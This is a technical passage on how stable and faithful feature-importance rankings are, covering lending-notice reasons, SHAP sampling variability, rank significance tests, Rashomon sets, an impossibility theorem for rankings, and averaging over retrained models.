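That test requires choosing a reference profile. The bank's researchers discussed several options but illustrated the method with a favourable value, the 75th percentile, for every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using an applicant close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one example in the official interpretation compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. A reference near the threshold also shows applicants more directly where they fell short.

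How a ranking should treat interactions is harder to settle. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

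Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also choose different notices here. The table applies both formulas to the same numbers, with the reference profile replacing removed factors.

| Reasons named | Total Shapley share | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Credit use, late payments | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |

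Sufficiency gives the same result as the Shapley method, while a notice that includes credit use scores higher on comprehensiveness. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not solve the problem in general. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor.

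Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. They note that the Shapley method avoids counting a joint effect twice, but that the notice is also meant to help applicants find errors and improve their applications. They also cite an earlier warning that ambiguity in explanations can let providers choose ones that are hard to contest. A lender that may choose its own test of faithfulness has similar freedom, unless it must publish and defend the test.

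## How stable a ranking is under resampling and retraining

Two analysts can follow the same procedure and get different rankings. One reason is sampling error in the scores, which occurs even when the model is fixed. SHAP programs usually average over randomly chosen feature subsets or background examples, and permutation importance averages over a finite test set, so a second run gives slightly different scores. Taking more samples reduces this error.

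The second reason is that the analysts may have different models. Retraining with a new random seed or new data can produce a model that predicts equally well but relies on different features. Taking more samples from one model cannot reduce this variation.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. With n features, and dᵢ the difference between feature i's two ranks, it is

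1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Spearman's rank correlation counts all positions equally, so many unimportant features with stable ranks can hide changes at the top. If the top five of 47 features swap places with the next five, the correlation is still 0.99, even though the two top-five lists share no features.

Jaccard overlap compares only the top features in each ranking, ignoring their order. It is the number of features that appear in both top lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two top-five lists that share three features have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43.

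Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, also use rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top positions. Let A_ℓ be the share of the first ℓ features that the two rankings have in common, d the number of features, and p = 1 − 1/d. Then

RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + … + p^(d−1)A_d) + p^d

The table compares the ranking ABCD with three others, each of which swaps two neighbours.

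| Other ranking | Spearman | Top-two Jaccard | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACD | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| ACBD | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| ABDC | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Only rank-biased overlap treats a change of leader as the most serious of the three.

### Testing the ranks of one model

In the 2025 version of their paper, Goldwasser and Hooker test whether the observed top features of a fixed model really rank highest. Most importance scores are averages over random samples. With enough samples, each score is approximately normal around its true value, and the analyst can estimate its variance.

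An ordinary significance test would be too lenient, because the analyst picks the top feature after seeing the scores, and a feature can come first by luck. The corrected test compares the top feature, with score x₁ and variance σ₁², with each rival j in turn:

1. Compute m = (σⱼ²x₁ + σ₁²xⱼ)/(σ₁² + σⱼ²). This is the best estimate of the common true score if the two features are tied.
2. Let c be the larger of m and the highest score among the remaining features. The top feature had to exceed c to come first.
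3. Compute the p-value [1 − Φ((x₁ − m)/τ)] / [1 − Φ((c − m)/τ)], where τ = σ₁²/√(σ₁² + σⱼ²) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probability that a tied feature would score at least x₁, given that it came first.
4. Take the largest p-value over all rivals. If it is at most α, the chosen error rate, the test verifies the top rank.

Suppose the top two features score 0.30 and 0.28, each with a standard error of 0.02. Then m and c are both 0.29. The numerator is 0.24 and the denominator 0.5, so the p-value is 0.48, and the scores are very weak evidence that the first feature ranks highest. When m and c are equal, the test compares the gap between the two scores with the standard error of that gap. At the 5% level, the gap must be at least 1.96 times its standard error.

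To verify an ordered list, the analyst tests the first feature against all the others, then the second against those below it, and so on until a test fails. The ranks verified before that point are all correct with probability at least 1 − α. A second procedure verifies which features belong to the top K, for a K chosen in advance, but not their order. It tests each feature in the top K against each feature outside it.

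Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) instead use simultaneous confidence intervals that account for every pairwise comparison. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, so under Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/190, or about 0.00026, before the analyst can order any pair at the 5% level. The threshold rises as more pairs pass. This approach has the advantage of covering the whole ranking, while the tests of Goldwasser and Hooker stop at the first failure.

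Goldwasser and Hooker tried their tests on neural networks trained on five datasets. For each dataset, they chose 30 test inputs at random and ran two SHAP estimators 50 times on each. They counted a run as an error if it verified a rank or set that differed from the most common result. In all 60 combinations of dataset, estimator, procedure and allowed error rate, the share of errors stayed within the allowed rate for every input.

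The test often verified few ranks. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, it could not verify even the top feature for over a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. The median number of verified ranks was one at the strictest setting and two at a permitted error rate of 20%. The method tended to verify more ranks than Neuhof and Benjamini's method at every error rate.

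The guarantee assumes that the scores are independent, which is only approximately true for estimators that use the same samples for every feature. It also covers only the model under test, so a verified top feature can lose its place after retraining.

### How many samples a rank needs

When a test fails for two features, Goldwasser and Hooker estimate how many samples per feature would have been enough:

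n = (z/gap)² × (v₁ + v₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the variances of single samples, and z is the normal value for an error rate of α/2 in one tail. For a gap of 0.02, variances of 0.04 each and an error rate of 10%, z is 1.645, so

n = (1.645/0.02)² × 0.08 ≈ 541

Halving the gap to 0.01 would raise this to about 2,160. Features with nearly equal scores are therefore very hard to order, and an exact tie can never be resolved.

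The formula also underestimates the sample size needed. It gives the size at which an observed gap of exactly 0.02 just passes the test. In a fresh sample, the observed gap is equally likely to be larger or smaller than the true one, so a test with 541 samples confirms the order only about half the time. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a buffer of perhaps 10%, but this raises the chance of confirming the order only to about 53%. An 80% chance requires about 1,240 samples per feature.

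*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) proves a cruder condition that does not assume normality. Two independent scores are ranked correctly with probability at least 1 − ε if their variances sum to at most ε times the squared gap. For the same gap, variances and error rate, this condition requires 2,000 samples per feature.

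Adding samples until a test passes makes a false result more likely, because each extra look at the data is another chance for one. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. StableSHAP discards the samples for both features whenever their comparison fails, then draws new ones. In one census example, it used only the initial 100 samples for marital status, the clear top feature, and drew more for features that were harder to separate. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples and uses a sequential test that remains valid however often the analyst checks the results. This test is stricter, and in nine of ten settings SPRT-SHAP failed to confirm an ordered top five within its budget.

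### Repeated explanations of one model

Another approach is to run an explainer many times on the same input and see how much the features' scores overlap. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times per input and estimated the distribution of every feature's score. They defined a distance between two distributions that is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if every pair of its top k features is separated by at least a chosen distance.

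For two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart, the distance is 0.81, and a single run orders the features correctly 92% of the time. Adding runs shrinks a standard error but does not increase this distance, which describes the result of a single run. On two of the four datasets, SHAP used enough samples to give almost identical scores every time, so its distances were all 1. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME.

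Rankings are less stable when the explainer uses fewer samples. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background examples, a number common in SHAP tutorials, to fill in the features that SHAP treats as absent. For one loan application that a neural network confidently rejected, two runs of SHAP gave top-three lists with no feature in common.

Their largest changes came from a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. When the model was fixed and only the explainer's random seed changed, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The top feature was much more stable for the same network design on German Credit and on a diabetes dataset, where the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

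The size of the change in scores did not show that the ranking was unstable. Hwang and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the scores from two runs and compared it with a random reference model. The share of comparisons above the reference rounded to 0% on every dataset. A tiny change can reorder features whose scores are almost equal. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable ranking either.

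Replacing the random background examples with cluster averages made the runs much more consistent, but it also changed what SHAP was estimating. On the borrower data, between 78% and 90% of the cluster-average explanations had a top three that differed from the full-background result by more than the random reference. Runs can therefore agree on a ranking that a fuller calculation would not produce.

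### Retraining and changing the kind of model

Hwang and colleagues also compared the two sources of change, first varying the explainer's seed with the model fixed, then varying the training seed with the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two smaller datasets, with 392 and 988 examples, and changing the explainer's seed caused more on the two with about 45,000. One likely reason is that models trained on more data resemble each other more closely, while the background sample stayed at 100 examples. The experiment used only five runs per setting and did not fully control the explainer's random choice of feature subsets.

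*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports an experiment in which retraining the model changed feature rankings much more than repeating SHAP on the same model. The dataset covered breast cancer and had 569 examples and 30 features, which form 435 pairs. A pair counted as unstable if its order changed in more than 10% of comparisons. Repeating SHAP on one neural network made 11% of pairs unstable, or 4% with a larger background sample. Training 20 networks made 87% unstable. These rankings were global, so averaging over many predictions had already removed some of the noise from SHAP.

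Changing the training data can also make a ranking unstable. In another experiment, Caraker and colleagues trained boosted trees and found 67 unstable pairs of features when they changed only the random choices made during training. When they fixed those choices and trained each model on a different 80% of the data, they found 45.

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) used 47 features to predict whether 5,964 shipments of medical supplies went by air or by surface transport. They trained a linear model, three neural networks and two tree ensembles on 20 random splits of the data, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value.

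| Comparison | Correlation of full rankings | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, between splits | 0.92 | not quoted |
| Tree ensembles, between splits | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Different kinds of model, after averaging over splits | 0.83 to 0.98 | 0.44 on average |

The last row measures differences between kinds of model, because averaging over the splits removes most of the sampling and retraining noise. The high correlations mainly reflect agreement that most of the 47 features have little importance. An average overlap of 0.44 is about the same as two models sharing three of their top five features. Individual pairs shared from one to all five.

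The first two rows mix the two sources of change. Each split altered the training data, the model, the background examples and the predictions that SHAP explained, so the study did not isolate the effect of retraining. The models' average accuracy also varied, from 83.3% to 86.8%, and the more accurate models relied more on shipment characteristics such as weight and less on the destination country. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in how well the models learned the problem.

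### Model class reliance

Comparing a handful of trained models can miss others that predict just as well. Fisher and colleagues instead consider every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. They call this a Rashomon set, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the range of model reliance (the factor by which shuffling a feature multiplies the loss) over the Rashomon set:

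[lowest model reliance, highest model reliance]

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical inputs with variance 1, and the target equals their shared value plus noise with variance 1. Every model of the form

s = a x₁ + (1 − a) x₂

makes the same predictions and has a squared error of 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 1 + 2a². If a can be anything from 0 to 1, model class reliance for x₁ runs from 1 (no reliance) to 3. By symmetry, the range for x₂ is the same, so the data give no reason to rank either input first.

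If the whole range for a feature lies well above 1, every good model in the class relies heavily on that feature. If the range stays close to 1, none of them relies on it much. The range depends on the model class. Without limits on the weights, a could be 10, with a weight of −9 on x₂, and the reliance on x₁ would be 201. The range also depends on the analyst's choice of ε, since a larger value can widen the range but never narrow it.

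Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They had its scores but not its formula, so they studied a class of kernel models that predicted the scores well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the main factors. This conclusion depends on at least one good model in the class relying on those variables as much as COMPAS does. Their procedures for computing the range cover linear and kernel models, but computing it for neural networks remained an open problem.

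### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues turned the disagreement between good models into a theorem, which they published in May 2026. It concerns three properties of a ranking:

- The ranking is **faithful** to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance score in that model.
- It is **stable** if it is the same ranking for every model.
- It is **complete** if it places one feature above the other in every pair.

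The theorem states that if one model scores j above k and another scores k above j, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model. The proof is short:

1. By completeness, the ranking places one of the two features first. Suppose it is j.
2. By stability, j also ranks above k for the second model.
3. The second model gives k the higher score, so faithfulness requires k to rank above j, which is a contradiction.

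The proof is correct, but it does not need completeness. Faithfulness to the first model requires j to rank above k, and faithfulness to the second requires the reverse. One fixed ranking cannot do both, provided that it never places each of two features above the other, so faithfulness and stability conflict without completeness.

Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as a choice of two properties out of three, which is misleading under these definitions. A ranking that ties j and k gives up completeness but is still unfaithful to both models, since each model scores one feature higher than the other. Completeness matters only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, which requires only that a ranking never place two features in the opposite order to a model's scores. A tie then contradicts neither model, and an analyst can keep any two of the three properties. Caraker and colleagues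 switch to this weaker definition when they measure the unfaithfulness of ties.

They also say that all possible methods fall into exactly two families, unstable rankings of single models and stable averages with ties. An alphabetical ranking belongs to neither, because it is stable and has no ties but disagrees with half of the models about two interchangeable features. Their proof excludes such methods as suboptimal, so the claim covers only methods worth considering.

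### When good models disagree

The theorem assumes that models with opposite orders exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that such models must exist when two features are interchangeable in the data and the training method treats them alike. The two orders are then equally likely, apart from ties.

They present this as a result about correlated features, but correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a set of 32,581 loans, three pairs of features had correlations from 0.50 to 0.86, and none was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. In the breast cancer data, the largest tumour perimeter and the largest tumour area had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their flip rate was 48%, close to the 50% expected from random ordering.

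Correlation is not necessary either. Two independent features with equal effects will also swap places at random when an analyst draws new training data. What correlation does is make larger differences in importance hard to detect. In a linear regression with n examples, noise variance v, and two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between the estimated weights is about

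2v / [n(1 − ρ)]

Suppose two inputs have true weights of 1.05 and 0.95, the noise variance is 1 and there are 1,000 examples. If the inputs are independent, the estimated weights are in the wrong order about 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.9, this rises to 24%. FIRM gives near-duplicate inputs almost equal scores, but here it ranks them in the same order as their estimated weights, so its ranking is wrong just as often.

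It is less clear how much two features' effects must differ for boosted trees to rank them reliably. At a correlation of 0.9, two features whose effects differed by 0.2 had a flip rate of 48% in one of Caraker and colleagues' experiments and 0% in another.

### Bounds that rest on modelling axioms

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs by computer. The core theorem requires only that two models with opposite orders exist. Their numerical results also require axioms about how particular kinds of model behave.

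Under the axioms for boosted trees, a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it, and the first feature chosen from a correlated group receives a fixed share of the splits. That feature therefore appears more important than the others in the group by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which grows without limit as the correlation ρ approaches 1. The table compares this prediction with the ratios of split counts in trained models.

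| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

At high correlations, the prediction is too large by a factor of about three to eight. A corrected formula, 1/(1 − 0.6ρ²), fits trees with one split reasonably well but not trees of every depth. Caraker and colleagues describe these bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. The computer check guarantees that the bounds follow from the axioms, but experiments are needed to test whether the axioms describe real trees.

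### A survey of 77 datasets

To measure how often rankings are unstable, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the less common order.

Correlated feature pairs appeared in 71 datasets, and 52 datasets (68%) had at least one unstable pair. The share with an unstable pair was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. In a check on eight of the datasets with three different model settings, that share ranged from 50% to 75%.

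A dataset counted toward these figures if it had just one unstable pair, even if both features were near the bottom of the ranking. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, so it is more likely to contain an unstable one than a dataset with few features. The figures therefore do not mean that 68% of published rankings are wrong.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair near the 10% threshold. They calculate that the survey would detect a pair with a true rate of exactly 10% only 32% of the time. But a pair with a true rate of 5% also has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they varied independently, there would be a 79% chance of at least one crossing it. The true prevalence could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

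### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, calculating each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each one, and averaging the results. They call this method DASH. The predictions still come from the original model.

Averaging over M independently trained models divides the variance of each score by M. If two features differ in importance by Δ on average, and the standard deviation of this difference between models is σ, the average gives the wrong order no more than 5% of the time when

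M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ²

The formula resembles the one for samples from a single model, except that each sample is a complete training run. For tumour perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M must be about 120.

In simulations with groups of correlated features, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate within groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the SHAP values of one model made no difference because the instability came from training.

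Averaging reduced the flip rate more slowly for the tumour measurements, from 45% for both single models and averages of ten to 30% for averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report 0% for averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models for this test. If they drew each average from those models without repetition, every average of 50 would be identical. A normal approximation would give about a 14% chance of the wrong order for a gap of this size.

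Two interchangeable features get exactly equal average importance only if each happens to dominate equally often. Otherwise their averages differ slightly, and sorting them gives an arbitrary order. The analyst therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie, such as a gap of less than 1.96 standard errors. A tie under such a rule means that the analyst could not separate the features using these models, but might be able to with more.

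Reporting ties avoids false precision, but a hospital that can afford only one of two tied measurements still has to choose. The tie suggests that it could decide based on cost. Caraker and colleagues also propose reporting the total importance of a group of correlated features, which is usually more stable than how that importance is divided among them.

More seriously, an average over models no longer describes the model in use. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models with five correlated income features. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the rejection would have depended on which model the lender used. Averaging gives each applicant one answer, but the lender used only one of the models to make its decision, and that model may have relied on salary even if the average shows a tie between salary and bonus.

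Averaging therefore suits a researcher who wants to know which features good models tend to use. For a researcher who wants to explain or debug one particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own scores with a warning about which ranks would probably change after retraining.
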